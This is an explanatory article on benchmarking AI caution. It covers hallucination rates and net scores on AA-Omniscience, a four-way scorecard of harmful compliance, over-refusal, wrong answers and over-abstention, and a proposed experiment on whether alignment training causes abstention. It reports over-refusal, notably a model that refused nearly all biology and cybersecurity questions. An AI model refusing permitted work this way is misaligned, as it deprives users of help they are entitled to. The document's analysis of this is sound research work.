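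The net score also has a weakness, because a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36 models. This reflected the models' poor results more than a practical problem, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

### Results on version 1.1

In October 2026 the company replaced the question set. According to Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy and the 600 the company had published. It also adds new questions and corrects faulty ones, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Models score almost the same on the new public questions as on the private ones, which suggests that developers haven't trained much on the public ones.

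Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* on both net score and accuracy, while two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | at most about 66% | 4% | at most 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | at most about 66% | 4% | at most 64 |

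Fable's hallucination rate is calculated from its other two scores. It didn't get 21% of the questions right, including the roughly 12% of all questions that it answered incorrectly. Rounding could move the rate by about 6 points either way. The limits for Gemini are inferred from its absence from the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. No OpenAI model is in the top three on any of the three measures, although GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44, on the original question set late in its use.

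Only about 13% of Fable's answers were wrong, not counting partial answers. But when it didn't know something, it gave a wrong answer more often than not, whereas Gemini almost always declined or gave a partial answer. Which is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of L = 9, Fable would score about −29, which is worse than if it had declined every question. A Gemini model that knew only 30% of the answers would still do much better, getting about 3% wrong and scoring about +5.

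The prompt may also exaggerate the contrast. A model that takes "better to abstain" to mean that errors are very bad will decline whenever it has considerable doubt. But the net score penalizes an error no more than it rewards a right answer, so that model scores lower because of caution the prompt seemed to call for.

#### A low hallucination rate from a tiny model

LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, ranks third for hallucination rate, at 8%. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted when it tested Claude Fable 5 that accuracy on this benchmark rises strongly with size among open-weight models, so a model this small probably knows few of the answers. If it answers 5% of the questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 8% means that it gets 8% of the remaining 95% wrong, or 7.6% of all questions. About 60% of its answers would then be wrong, and its net score would be negative.

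An even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the older leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Its rate was 1%, and a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0%.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. It would still answer 12% of the questions wrongly, but the share it didn't answer correctly would fall from 21% to 20%, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20).

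That quirk affects the company's overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Fable now gets 7.9 points for accuracy and about 2.1 for its hallucination rate. If it learned those extra answers, it would get 8.0 and 2.0, a slightly lower total before rounding. A model that declined every question would get 5 of the 15 points, more than a model that answered every question and was right 49% of the time.

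#### A tie that hides a difference

Two earlier Claude models show why a single penalty isn't enough. On the original questions, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that the changes cancel out in the net score. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones.

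Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 tie only at L = 1. Fable 5.1 is ahead at L = 0, but at L = 3 it scores about −4.2, compared with about −0.6 for Fable 5. The upgrade would help someone using the model to suggest leads for a quiz but hurt someone using it to fill in medical records without checking.

A model's net score can also improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the benchmark, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. The newer model answered more often when uncertain, and this added more right answers than errors.

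### Four kinds of mistake

None of these numbers covers caution about harm. A full scorecard needs at least four: harmful compliance, over-refusal, wrong answers and over-abstention. Consider two assistants that each receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful:

| Mistake | Assistant X | Assistant Y | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with a harmful request | 2 | 8 | 30 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 100 | 10 | 1 |
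| Gives a wrong answer | 200 | 60 | 3 |
| Abstains when it would have been right | 10 | 60 | 1 |
| **Total cost** | **770** | **490** | |

X is cautious about harm but not about facts, and Y is the reverse. A tester who counted only unhelpful replies would find 110 from X and 70 from Y and conclude that X is more cautious, even though X makes more than three times as many factual errors as Y.

Y has the lower total penalty with these values. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 instead of 3, both assistants total 370. If it stays at 3 but the penalty for a harmful answer is 100, X totals 910 and Y totals 1,050. The ranking depends on the penalties chosen, which is a reason to publish the four rates separately, so that readers can apply their own penalties.

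Testers also need to weight the rates by how common each kind of request is in real use. If half the requests in a test were harmful, X would look far better than it would be for ordinary users. Refusing a harmless question deprives the user of a right answer only if the model had one to give, so testers should check over-refusals the same way they check over-abstentions.

Harmful compliance is probably the hardest of the four to count. In the audit of 21 open-weight models, the two judges agreed closely on refusals but poorly on which answers were harmful. Because this mistake carries the highest penalty, small grading errors can change the total a lot. If a judge misses two of X's harmful answers for every two it catches, X's penalty rises by 60.

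The two kinds of caution also get mixed up in leaderboards. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the index's tasks in its place, mostly science questions, so the score reflects both models. Counting every flagged question as declined would measure Fable alone, but would make its safety refusals look like gaps in knowledge. Testers should publish both scores, as Vals AI did.

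### What users lose when an answer is withheld

Scoring an abstention as 0 assumes that the user is no better or worse off than before asking. In practice, it depends on where else they can turn. If v is the value of getting no answer, the model should answer when

p > (v + L)/(1 + L).

Suppose L = 1, the user can find the answer elsewhere 80% of the time, and the time spent looking is worth 0.2. Then v = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the model should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. For a user who has no other source and has wasted time asking, v might be −0.2 and the threshold 40%. A model that applies one threshold to both users can therefore be too bold for the first and too cautious for the second.

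Abstaining does especially little harm to helpfulness if it triggers a web search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have less knowledge but decline more readily, may suit systems where another tool can take over. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which a search might reduce, from uncertainty due to an ambiguous question, which it can't. If a user writes "Springfield" without naming the state, the model needs to ask which one they mean.

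The loss also falls unevenly across users. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so a biologist would have found it almost useless.

There is little direct evidence about the size of these losses. The user studies that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite cover only answers that people received. They suggest that unnecessary doubt wastes time, but they don't measure how often people who don't get an answer find one elsewhere, settle for a worse source or give up.

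A trial could measure this by giving people real tasks and randomly assigning them an assistant with a low or high threshold for answering. Researchers would record whether each person got the right answer, how long it took, and what they did after an abstention. They could then use the results to estimate v, which is now mostly a guess.

### A test of whether alignment causes caution

A scorecard can show that an aligned model is cautious, but not that alignment caused the caution. Comparing the model before and after alignment training isn't enough to show this either, because almost any further training may change how often a model answers.

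In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to write short, plain replies in Korean, with no mention of abstention. The test used 8,139 questions about social groups where the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". Before this training, the model wrongly named someone in 18.6% of cases.

Han also trained control versions on the same 519 prompts with different replies, three times each. The table gives the change in the answer rate, in percentage points:

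| Replies used in training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original long replies | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Original replies, cut short | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Rewritten in the short style | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Short, with hedges and questions kept | −0.6 | +1.7 | −2.5 |

The short style raised the answer rate by an average of only 0.8 points over the starting model. The gain was 2.3 points over training on the original replies, because ordinary training on these prompts had made the model more cautious. The last row shows why relying on a single run is risky, since three versions trained on identical text led to three different conclusions about whether hedged examples increase caution.

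The sample was also less informative than its size suggests, because the questions came from only 264 templates and questions from the same template share their wording. When Han accounted for this, only one of the three short-style runs clearly differed from the starting model, but the difference between the short style and the original replies remained.

#### Separating answering less from knowing more

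The number of wrong answers is the answer rate multiplied by the error rate among answers. When it changes, both may have changed. With a for the answer rate and e for the error rate among answers, the change in wrong answers is exactly

e₀ × (change in a) + a₁ × (change in e),

where 0 marks the value before training and 1 the value after. Going from model A to model B, the answer rate falls from 100% to 60% and the error rate among answers from 40% to 17%. The first term is −16 questions and the second is −14, which together give the 30 fewer errors.

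A and B are the same model with the same knowledge. B's error rate is lower only because it answered a different, easier set of questions, so the second term doesn't measure an improvement in knowledge. Han makes the same point about stereotyped answers, which the Korean study measured with this formula. A later stage of safety training reduced their rate by about 9 points, almost entirely because the model answered less often. That doesn't show that the model's preference for stereotyped answers changed. It also doesn't show that the model became more cautious in general, because the safety examples covered the same kinds of social situation as the test.

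To separate knowledge from selection, researchers can first make every version answer every question, which measures its knowledge. They can then give all versions the same list of right and wrong answers and record which ones each version would submit. With a shared list, a version can't appear better at selecting just because its own answers are better.

#### Length and graders

Longer replies have more room for caveats, so training that shortens replies can seem to remove caution. Han counted the warnings that Korean investment rules call for, such as the risk of losing money. The model trained to write shorter replies included them about 22 percentage points less often than the starting model. When both were told to write replies of the same length, the gap shrank to 3 to 5 points for lengths of 400 characters or more and was indistinguishable from zero for 200 or fewer.

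Setting the length in the prompt worked better than correcting for it statistically. The correction reversed the direction of the effect because length was itself a result of the training. Han couldn't later confirm which version had produced which of these replies, so the figures are less reliable than those for the social questions.

Automatic graders may also work better on one model version's style than on another's. Agreement scores for Han's two methods of detecting warnings ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, depending on which version wrote the text. A grader that has been checked on only one version may therefore not be reliable on the others.

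#### The full design

The Tülu 3 series is a good starting point because its developers published every stage. The experiment would need these controls:

| Control | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| For each stage, a twin trained on neutral replies to the same prompts | Any further training would have had the same effect |
| A version of each stage without the safety examples | The change came from some other part of alignment training |
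| At least four training runs of each version | One run was unusual |
| Identical worked examples for all versions, with and without the chat template | Base models don't understand the task, or the template causes the caution |
| Several ways to word an abstention, with answer options in rotated order | The model responds to a phrase or prefers a letter |
| Forced answers to every question | One version knows more than another |
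| One list of supplied answers for all versions | Better answers look like better selection |
| Assigned reply lengths | Longer replies leave more room for hedges |
| Human checks of replies from every version, without knowing which wrote them | The grader misreads one version's style |

Each version needs at least four runs for statistical reasons. With three runs of each, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups, so even a perfect separation has a p-value of 0.10. With four runs of each, there are 70 ways, and a perfect separation has a p-value of 0.03. Using a variety of abstention wordings matters at least as much, because adding one line to a prompt raised small models' abstention from 20% to 91%.

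Researchers should also vary the strength of the evidence and the stakes separately in their test questions. Weak evidence and high stakes often occur together, for example in questions about experimental drugs, so a model that is cautious only about alarming subjects can appear to be responding to weak evidence.

Suppose the prompt supplies a number from an old record and explains that records of this kind are right either 95% or 60% of the time. The number is either a date for a museum caption, where an error costs 1, or the maximum load of a lift, where it costs 9. The thresholds are then 50% and 90%, and different kinds of caution produce different patterns:

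| Kind of model | Caption, 95% | Caption, 60% | Lift, 95% | Lift, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the answering rule | Answers | Answers | Answers | Abstains |
| Responds only to weak evidence | Answers | Abstains | Answers | Abstains |
| Responds only to high stakes | Answers | Answers | Abstains | Abstains |
| Is reluctant in general | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |

Real models would abstain at different rates across the cases rather than switch cleanly between answering and abstaining. If alignment moved a model towards the first row, it would have trained the model to weigh evidence against consequences. If abstention rose by a similar amount in all four cases, alignment would only have made the model less likely to answer. Half of the prompts should state the cost of an error as a number and half should leave it to be inferred from the setting, because a model may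 respond to the danger of a wrong load limit without being able to use a penalty of 9.

Training an aligned version and a neutral twin at each of three stages, with four runs per version, takes 24 runs. The versions without safety examples add up to 12 more. For the comparison of reply styles, Han trained 12 versions by adjusting a small set of added weights, so an experiment of this size is probably feasible for open models. Only the developers of the leading assistants could run it on those assistants, because no one else has the intermediate versions.
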